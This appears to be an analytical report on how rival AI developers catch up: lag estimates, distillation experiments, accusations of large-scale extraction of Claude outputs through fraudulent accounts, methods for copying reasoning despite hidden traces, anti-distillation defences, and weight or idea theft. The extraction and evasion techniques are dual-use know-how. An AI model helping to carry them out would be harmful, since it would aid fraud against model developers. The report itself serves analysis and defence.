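| Lag | Leader's horizon divided by follower's | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 14 months | 14.8 | 1.8 hours |

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where every 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

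The absolute gap can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. With a four-month lag, the leader's 27-hour horizon is now 14.5 hours longer than the follower's. If both horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be ten times as long in a year, and the difference will be about 146 hours. The ratio will still be 2.2, so the gap will look the same on a logarithmic scale like Sytsma's.

If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, even the ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's grows. When horizons double every seven months, a four-month lag makes the leader's horizon only 1.5 times as long as the follower's. Kokotajlo's accelerating cars illustrate the same effect. The leader still has each new capability to itself for only four months, but it gains more in that time.

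### What comparisons of released models miss

All these estimates leave out unreleased models. In the table of companies, Anthropic appears almost two months behind the frontier in April 2026, but it had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally since February. When CAISI later tested that model, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on five of nine benchmarks. Anthropic was probably about level with OpenAI's best released model, and OpenAI may also have had a better one it had not released.

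Even for released models, the estimates count from the release date rather than the date the model was finished. Suppose a leader finishes a model and releases it six months later. A follower finishes an equal model three months after that release and releases it one month later. The measured lag is four months, but the follower finished nine months after the leader. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so such delays can be as long as the measured lags.

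The estimates also cannot distinguish copying from independent progress. In Gan's model, a follower that learns from the leader can end up a steady distance behind. Two developers that never saw each other's work would also stay a steady distance apart if they advanced at the same speed and one started later.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Copying could explain part of the saving in computing power, but so could Moonshot's own improvements in training methods. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, but that claim needs evidence about the copying itself, which estimates of computing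 power don't provide.

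## Copying a released model from its outputs: experiments and reported campaigns

Evidence about copying comes from experiments and from accusations. In the experiments, researchers train one model on another's answers and measure what it learns. The accusations, which American companies and agencies have made against Chinese developers, concern frontier models. Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence behind the accusations, so the experiments are easier to check, but most of the experiments use small models.

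To distil a model, the "teacher", a developer sends it many questions or tasks and saves the replies. The developer then trains its own model, the "student", to predict those replies piece by piece, which makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher did. If the replies include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns to work through problems in similar steps.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learned from the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to every possible next word. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might put 97% on Canberra and 2% on Sydney, and a student that sees both numbers learns more than one that sees only "Canberra". Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually reveal these probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open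 models, therefore prefers to describe what their customers can do as "training on synthetic data" rather than distillation.

Either way, the student's developer needs the teacher's replies, which an announcement or a set of test scores doesn't provide. A rival can therefore start distilling a model only once the model's developer lets outsiders use it.

### What transfers and what doesn't

In 2023 many people believed that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by imitating it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments), mostly from ChatGPT conversations shared online. Crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the best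 imitator's answers as equal or better.

However, the imitators did no better on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving than they had before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style without its accuracy. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. When trained on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of one factual test, the imitators quickly approached its accuracy on that test. Starting with a larger model still helped far more than adding imitation data.

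Starting models have improved a great deal since then, and teachers now produce long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts that at around 4 billion tokens and gives these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
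|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's performance on all three tests. The smallest kept less than half of it on AIME and GPQA but still scored respectably on MATH, so testing it on MATH alone would overstate how much it had learned.

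Software skills also transfer, though the measured gains vary. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted tasks drawn from 5,000 coding queries while a 27-billion-parameter model guided it. Its success rate on three tests of repairing real software rose by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) trained a model on more than 200,000 records of AI agents doing software work. It solved 61.7% of the problems in a standard test, but only 36.8% in a harder version.

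The teachers in *Open-SWE-Traces* were Chinese models, one from MiniMax. If MiniMax's models learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, these students may have gained some of Claude's ability indirectly. Once an open-weight model has a skill, other developers can copy it from that model's outputs without querying the original teacher.

Training on a stronger model's successful work doesn't always improve the student model. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), student models improved after training on successful work by Claude and by a large Qwen model, but got worse after training on equally successful work by OpenAI's o3-mini. That model often reasoned in one turn and used its tools in the next, and the students learned to reason without ever using a tool. Joining the two turns fixed the problem. A developer that buys a strong model's answers may therefore still need a good deal of research to benefit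 from them.

Facts can be harder to pass on than skills. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a teacher model that had learned the answers to 809 questions about recent facts scored 84.55% on them. When a student model practiced the same questions with the teacher's guidance, its score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%, although the same method did improve students' mathematics. A likely reason is that the teacher can't reinforce a correct fact if the student never produces it. Training directly on written answers avoids this problem, which may be why Gudibande and colleagues succeeded with their factual test.

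### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts. The American think tank SCSP collects both sets of figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

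| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning and long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies |

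Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is right, a rival can begin copying a model within a day of its release, though it still has to use the answers to train a finished model.

Anthropic traced the accounts through network and account records and says other companies confirmed some of the activity. Its post contains no records outsiders could check.

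The White House soon made the same complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about campaigns by mostly Chinese actors. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

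On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation, in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

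China's government rejected the accusations. In July its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that they lacked any evidence, and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment, according to its report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), published by ABC News.

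The ministry has a point about American companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. That difference in permission matters for law and diplomacy, but it doesn't affect how much a student model learns.

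### Checking the claims against the calendar

Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for restrictions on selling chips to China. It argued in the same post that Chinese progress is misleading evidence against those restrictions, because much of it came from American models. The agencies want to protect American technological leadership, and the Chinese ministries want to avoid sanctions and present their industry as self-reliant. Release dates are more useful evidence than motives because anyone can check them.

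The agencies list 12 models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but the list doesn't fit the original R1, released in January 2025, because at least eight of the models came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Three of those eight (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August or September 2025, after the period from late 2024 to mid-2025 when the agencies say the distillation took place.

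DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind, and they should have said which version they meant. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough to have helped train the original, but the list can't explain R1's sudden success in January 2025. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

The claim about Kimi K3 matters more here because it concerns how quickly a rival can use a new model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and soon had to shut it off because of American export controls, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the export-control order to 12 June and the model's return to 1 July. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for only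 about 18 of the 37 days since its launch.

That was probably long enough to collect the data. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 640,000 a day over 45 days. At that rate, Moonshot could have gathered, in less than two days, as many replies as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Money was not much of an obstacle either. Fortune gives Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens, so 4 billion tokens would have cost about $200,000.

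Moonshot had much less time to use the data. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of work on K3. Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models.

The agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Both statements could be true if Moonshot gathered a lot of data but too late for it to make much difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, would be a better model to check for an effect. The short interval between Fable 5 and K3 also does not rule out that Moonshot learned from older Claude models, which it had been able to use for much longer.

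### How much of the catching up it explains

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gained. DeepSeek comes first in Anthropic's account but made less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. Lambert expected so few exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

He took the other two campaigns more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model that he worked on, was trained on about 20 billion tokens of similar material in one stage. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not consider distillation crucial to Chinese developers' results there.

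One reason is the growing importance of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. A developer can buy example answers from a rival, but its own model has to make the attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Lambert argues that distillation is most useful for getting a model started in an area where it is weak, and that much work remains after that. He thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

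Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in April when it asked how a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Epoch considered whether smaller developers could out-invent the leaders, reproduce their methods, or train on their models' answers. It doubted that they would out-invent companies with more chips and better-paid researchers. Reproducing methods helps, but the leaders can learn from smaller developers too, and a developer that learns a method still has to run its own training.

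Epoch found distillation the most promising of the three. Its evidence, which it called patchy, suggested that distillation could make a given amount of computing power several times as effective. If the factor were four, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to two and a half times. The savings on single tests can be much larger. Distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pre-training computing power needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch warned against relying on such results, because distilled models may do well on the tests their makers care about and worse elsewhere.

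Epoch's figures are also evidence against the agencies' description of distillation as the core of these companies' work. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Companies that mainly copied would probably need fewer experiments, though some of these may be about how best to use another model's answers.

The American lead over China grew from about three points in January 2025 to about nine in November, on approximate readings that SCSP took from Epoch's index. According to the agencies, more Chinese companies began distilling during that period. The lead might have grown even more without distillation, so the gap between the countries doesn't show whether distillation helped Chinese companies keep up.

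A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developer adds good data and further training of its own. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, therefore overstated the case in September when he said that Chinese companies "can never get ahead" because they distil American models. But a rival that has to wait for the next American release will find it hard to stay ahead for long.

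### Countermeasures and who pays for them

**Hidden reasoning.** Most companies that sell reasoning models show customers only a short summary of how the model reached its answer, so users lose a way to check that answer. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, which academic researchers had been using in their own work.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of altering or cutting a model's answers. Each time, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained on answers to 10,000 prompts from one with 14 billion. Only removing the working made a large difference:

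| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Teacher's own maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | About 72% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | About 60% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Jiang concluded that removing the working protects mathematical skill from being copied but makes the model far less useful to honest users. The teacher's fall to 12.6% is strange, though, since deleting the working after a model has finished shouldn't change its final answer. The procedure may also have damaged many of the answers, in which case the experiment exaggerates both the protection and the loss to users. Coding was unaffected, probably because a program already shows how it solves the problem.

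A determined rival can also get around hidden reasoning to some extent. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning that fitted the answers and summaries of a closed OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. Student models trained on this invented reasoning did much better at mathematics and science than those trained only on the answers and summaries.

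But they remained well short of GPT-5.4 mini and gained little or nothing in coding. When Zhang and colleagues had an open model about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, training on the open model's visible reasoning worked roughly as well or better. The trick is therefore most useful for copying a closed model that is well ahead of every open one, which is also when the leader has the most to lose.

Some defences change the teacher model's reasoning so that it trains student models poorly, while keeping the final answer correct. These defences can work against a simple copier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewritten reasoning harmed stronger students more than weaker ones.

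Defenses against copying can also make a model's output harder to read. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), earlier methods filled the reasoning with nonsense words, repetition and abrupt changes of subject. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that one of these methods sometimes switched languages partway through an English answer and cost more to run. Both papers propose methods meant to keep the text readable.

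The protection may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a student model can recover through further training, which frontier developers do anyway. A company that already hides its model's reasoning also gains little from spoiling it, because Zhang and colleagues needed only correct answers.

The American agencies recommend subtly altering replies only for suspected distillers. That would spare most customers, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic reports that one network mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, so mistakes seem likely.

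Anthropic looks for unusual patterns of use and shares what it finds with other companies. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudulent users most often exploited those routes. As a result, honest students and small companies must now pass stricter checks before they can use Claude.

These checks can catch a campaign, as they did with MiniMax, but little evidence suggests that they stop copying. The activity Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began two months after the February announcement and involved more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying, so the total may not have grown. Government action may not help much either. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American plan would deter Chinese developers.

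**Limited release.** A developer can keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers. Epoch AI notes that this would make it hard for others to keep up through distillation. It is the most reliable of these defences but also the most expensive, since other honest customers lose access and the developer loses their business. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to outside programmers.

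The blog Interconnected, which is separate from Lambert's newsletter, argues that even this would only delay Chinese developers. Losing access to American models would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of data from their own devices and video services.

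## Leaks that need no release: theft, departing staff and publication

Keeping a model inside the company prevents rivals from distilling it, but they can still steal its weights or methods, hire people who know the methods, and learn a good deal from what the developer announces.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Model weights are very large files. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. If a company kept a model of that size on servers that let out no more than one megabyte a second, a thief would need about eight days to copy the weights over the network, and security staff could notice the steady flow of data. Two thousand pages of plain text, or about six megabytes, would take about six seconds to copy.

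Anthropic announced such limits on outgoing data in May 2025. A thief can partly get around them by storing each weight less precisely, which might halve the file, or by reaching the servers in person, since 700 gigabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive. But the file's size still gives defenders time to react.

They have no such time when an idea leaks. The central idea behind reasoning models is to let a model write out its thinking at length and reward it when the final answer is right. Anyone who hears this once can repeat it to a new employer. A rival still has to work out the details, as Samuel Slater's American partner found with his copied spinning machines, but it no longer has to guess which direction is worth pursuing.

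RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and set out five levels of security. The highest would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and RAND judged that no company could reach it without years of work and government help. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked whether the company could stop a state that made stealing its weights a top priority. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, by Schneider and Mittelsteadt, quotes his answer: "No. They would succeed." Anthropic announced protections in 2025 that were meant to stop most attackers, but it said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed at the company.

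The best-known leaks of model weights began with a limited release. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a model that Mistral had supplied privately. Weights are much harder to steal when they stay on the developer's own servers.

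### What thieves have taken

The fullest record of a theft from an AI developer comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

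According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google found the uploads only at the end of 2023, after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. He had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered to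 pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

It is doubtful that the theft reduced Google's lead at all. The engineer's lawyer told the jury, referring to the designs, that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The claim is self-serving, but the sanctions and convictions don't disprove it, because they don't depend on anyone having built anything. The designs would also have been hard to use, because a start-up that knows how Google's chips work still needs a factory able to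 make them. Schneider and Mittelsteadt similarly argue that Chinese companies have struggled to turn stolen blueprints into commercial jets but can learn directly from software.

The case also suggests that the thieves who end up in court are the careless ones. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the theft went unnoticed for well over a year. Someone more careful, who memorised the important parts or photographed a screen, might have left no record.

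On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say an engineer on the product team, who was not authorised to use the room, had put it there two days earlier. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a single charge of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

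It is unclear what, if anything, he obtained. The device's contents were encrypted, and the complaint does not explain what he wanted with them. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). In late November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because many of a company's confidential files are neither weights nor code.

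Prosecutors also allege that the Saudi government supported the defendant. They say a Saudi military official paid for the defendant's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. According to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, his lawyers reply that the official is a relative by marriage, and that he had bought his family's original tickets for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. A judge released him on bond in November, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes prosecutors' attempt to return him to custody.

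Thieves can also learn a company's methods from employees' conversations on its office systems, even if its model weights are secure. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*.

### Staff who change employers

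Departing staff can take knowledge to a competitor without stealing a file. An engineer who has spent two years on training runs remembers which methods worked and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments failed, so the new employer can skip them. American law protects trade secrets even when they exist only in someone's memory, but it lets people use their general skill and experience, and a court can rarely separate the two exactly.

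Lawsuits over departing staff therefore tend to concern copied files. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get source code and data-centre methods. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it described what departing employees had done without plausibly alleging misconduct by the company. The judge allowed xAI to file a new version.

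In a third case, Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its competitor Mercor in September 2025 over a former employee who had allegedly taken more than 100 documents. The documents were about customers and strategy and had little to do with model training. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have the files destroyed.

These suits are poor evidence of how much knowledge moves between companies, because they depend on a download log or a confession, and good researchers can take most of what they know to a new employer without producing either. Hiring records are better evidence. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and within about two years of leaving they had a competing model. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in spring 2025, and that summer the company hired a group of OpenAI researchers. One of them, Shengjia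 Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Meta made him chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

Meta's Muse Spark, released the following April, was about two months behind the frontier on Epoch's scores. The new staff probably helped, but Meta also spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres in the same period, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from what the new staff knew.

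Employers can slow leaks through departing staff in some places. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Britain sometimes does, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to such agreements for up to a year. Rivals are typically four to eight months behind, so a researcher who waits a year brings them mostly old secrets. The company pays for that year, and may find it harder to recruit people who know about the clause.

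### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 is the best-documented case of a breakthrough that others reproduced without seeing how it worked. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 but hid the model's raw reasoning and gave no training recipe. It did say it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published graphs showing that accuracy kept rising as the model spent longer thinking.

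| Reasoning model | Developer | Date | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |

By DeepSeek's own figures, R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on competition mathematics but scored well below it on graduate-level science. The full R1 roughly matched the finished o1 on mathematics.

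OpenAI tried hard to keep o1 secret. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on the model, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Reuters nevertheless described an early version, called Q*, in November 2023, ten months before the release. Rivals showed nothing comparable in public during those ten months, when they had only the rumour, but did so about four months after the release gave them a demonstration.

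That pattern suggests that rivals learned more from the announcement than from the rumour. But this is only one case, and the rivals may have already made much progress by September. DeepSeek already had part of the method. In February 2024 it had published a technique, later used for R1, in which a model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely.

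### Was R1 independent?

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote the same week that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

The strongest evidence that DeepSeek worked independently of OpenAI is R1-Zero, a model it described alongside R1. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of reasoning to imitate and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. This training raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from OpenAI's service.

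In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the training data for R1-Zero's base model included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. Those answers could have made the base model easier to train, and R1-Zero's improvement doesn't rule that out.

DeepSeek probably worked out the training method for itself and learned from o1 that it was worth scaling up. If so, keeping the method secret would have gained OpenAI a few months at most. Hiding the result might have gained it more time, but OpenAI could hardly have sold o1 without revealing that it existed.

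A second case is closer to that of a model that was never released. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July 2025, nobody outside the company could use the model. Google DeepMind announced its own gold medal two days later, too soon to have learned anything from OpenAI's announcement. On 27 November, again 4.3 months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised mathematics model that reached gold-medal standard on the same problems. DeepSeek was working on problems that were already public, so the comparison somewhat overstates how quickly it caught up.

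Cases like these overstate how quickly secrets fail, because they leave out secrets that are still kept. If a developer found a method in 2024 that no rival has matched, and told nobody, outsiders would not know that it existed. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Until then, any historian counting secrets that had lasted would have missed this one. Although nothing leaked, academics in the United States invented the same methods in 1976 and 1977, when few people were looking for them. Many more people are now looking for better ways to train AI models.

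### Publishing less

Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI used it in the first GPT model. All eight authors eventually left Google, several of them to found AI companies.

Developers have since become much more guarded about what they publish. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training method from its March 2023 report on the model, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required several members of staff to approve them. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

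A six-month delay before publication is sensible if rivals need about four months to reproduce an advance they know about. By the time the paper appears, it has lost most of its competitive value, and its authors still get credit. The delay is less useful for ideas that outsiders can guess from the product, because rivals will start working on those as soon as the product goes on sale.

The embargo reduces researchers' goodwill toward the company. Academic scientists build careers on publications, and a former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". Some researchers had left over the policy. People who leave take their knowledge of unpublished work with them, so an embargo meant to protect ideas can help some of them reach competitors sooner.

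When a company withholds research, outsiders also lose a way to check its claims. The Financial Times' sources said that DeepMind had become reluctant to release research that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepSeek submitted R1 for review at *Nature*, and OpenAI has never put o1 through anything comparable. Eight referees examined the R1 paper and asked for more detail about the training data, and DeepSeek's statements about OpenAI's outputs came out of that review.

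## Use inside the company: whether a model pays off before release

A developer that withholds a model gives rivals no outputs to copy, but it also earns nothing from selling access. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how useful the model is to the company's own staff. If it speeds up AI research, they can use it to build a better model, use that one to build the next, and pull ahead without the company's public products revealing it. Sytsma's economic model represents this loop as self-reinforcing technology.

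Stix and colleagues, nearly all of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, expect the loop to make AI companies release less. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, already plans to release only one product, a superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep any weaker systems it builds along the way for internal use.

### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Half of the 20 with a clear opinion expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

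| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Chips that serve customers cannot also run research | 10 |
| Internal use | Others might copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Public release | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Public release | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Public release | Some companies' culture or business favours openness | 6 |
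| Public release | Outside experts would find valuable uses | 4 |
| Public release | The secret would get out anyway | 3 |

A former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so using it to serve customers would be a waste. But a start-up founder thought people overestimate how likely companies are to keep models secret, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors that revenue is growing. The former employee's estimate is right only if the model can replace researchers. It also depends on the company already having the chips, and much of the money for those comes from customers or from investors who expect customers.

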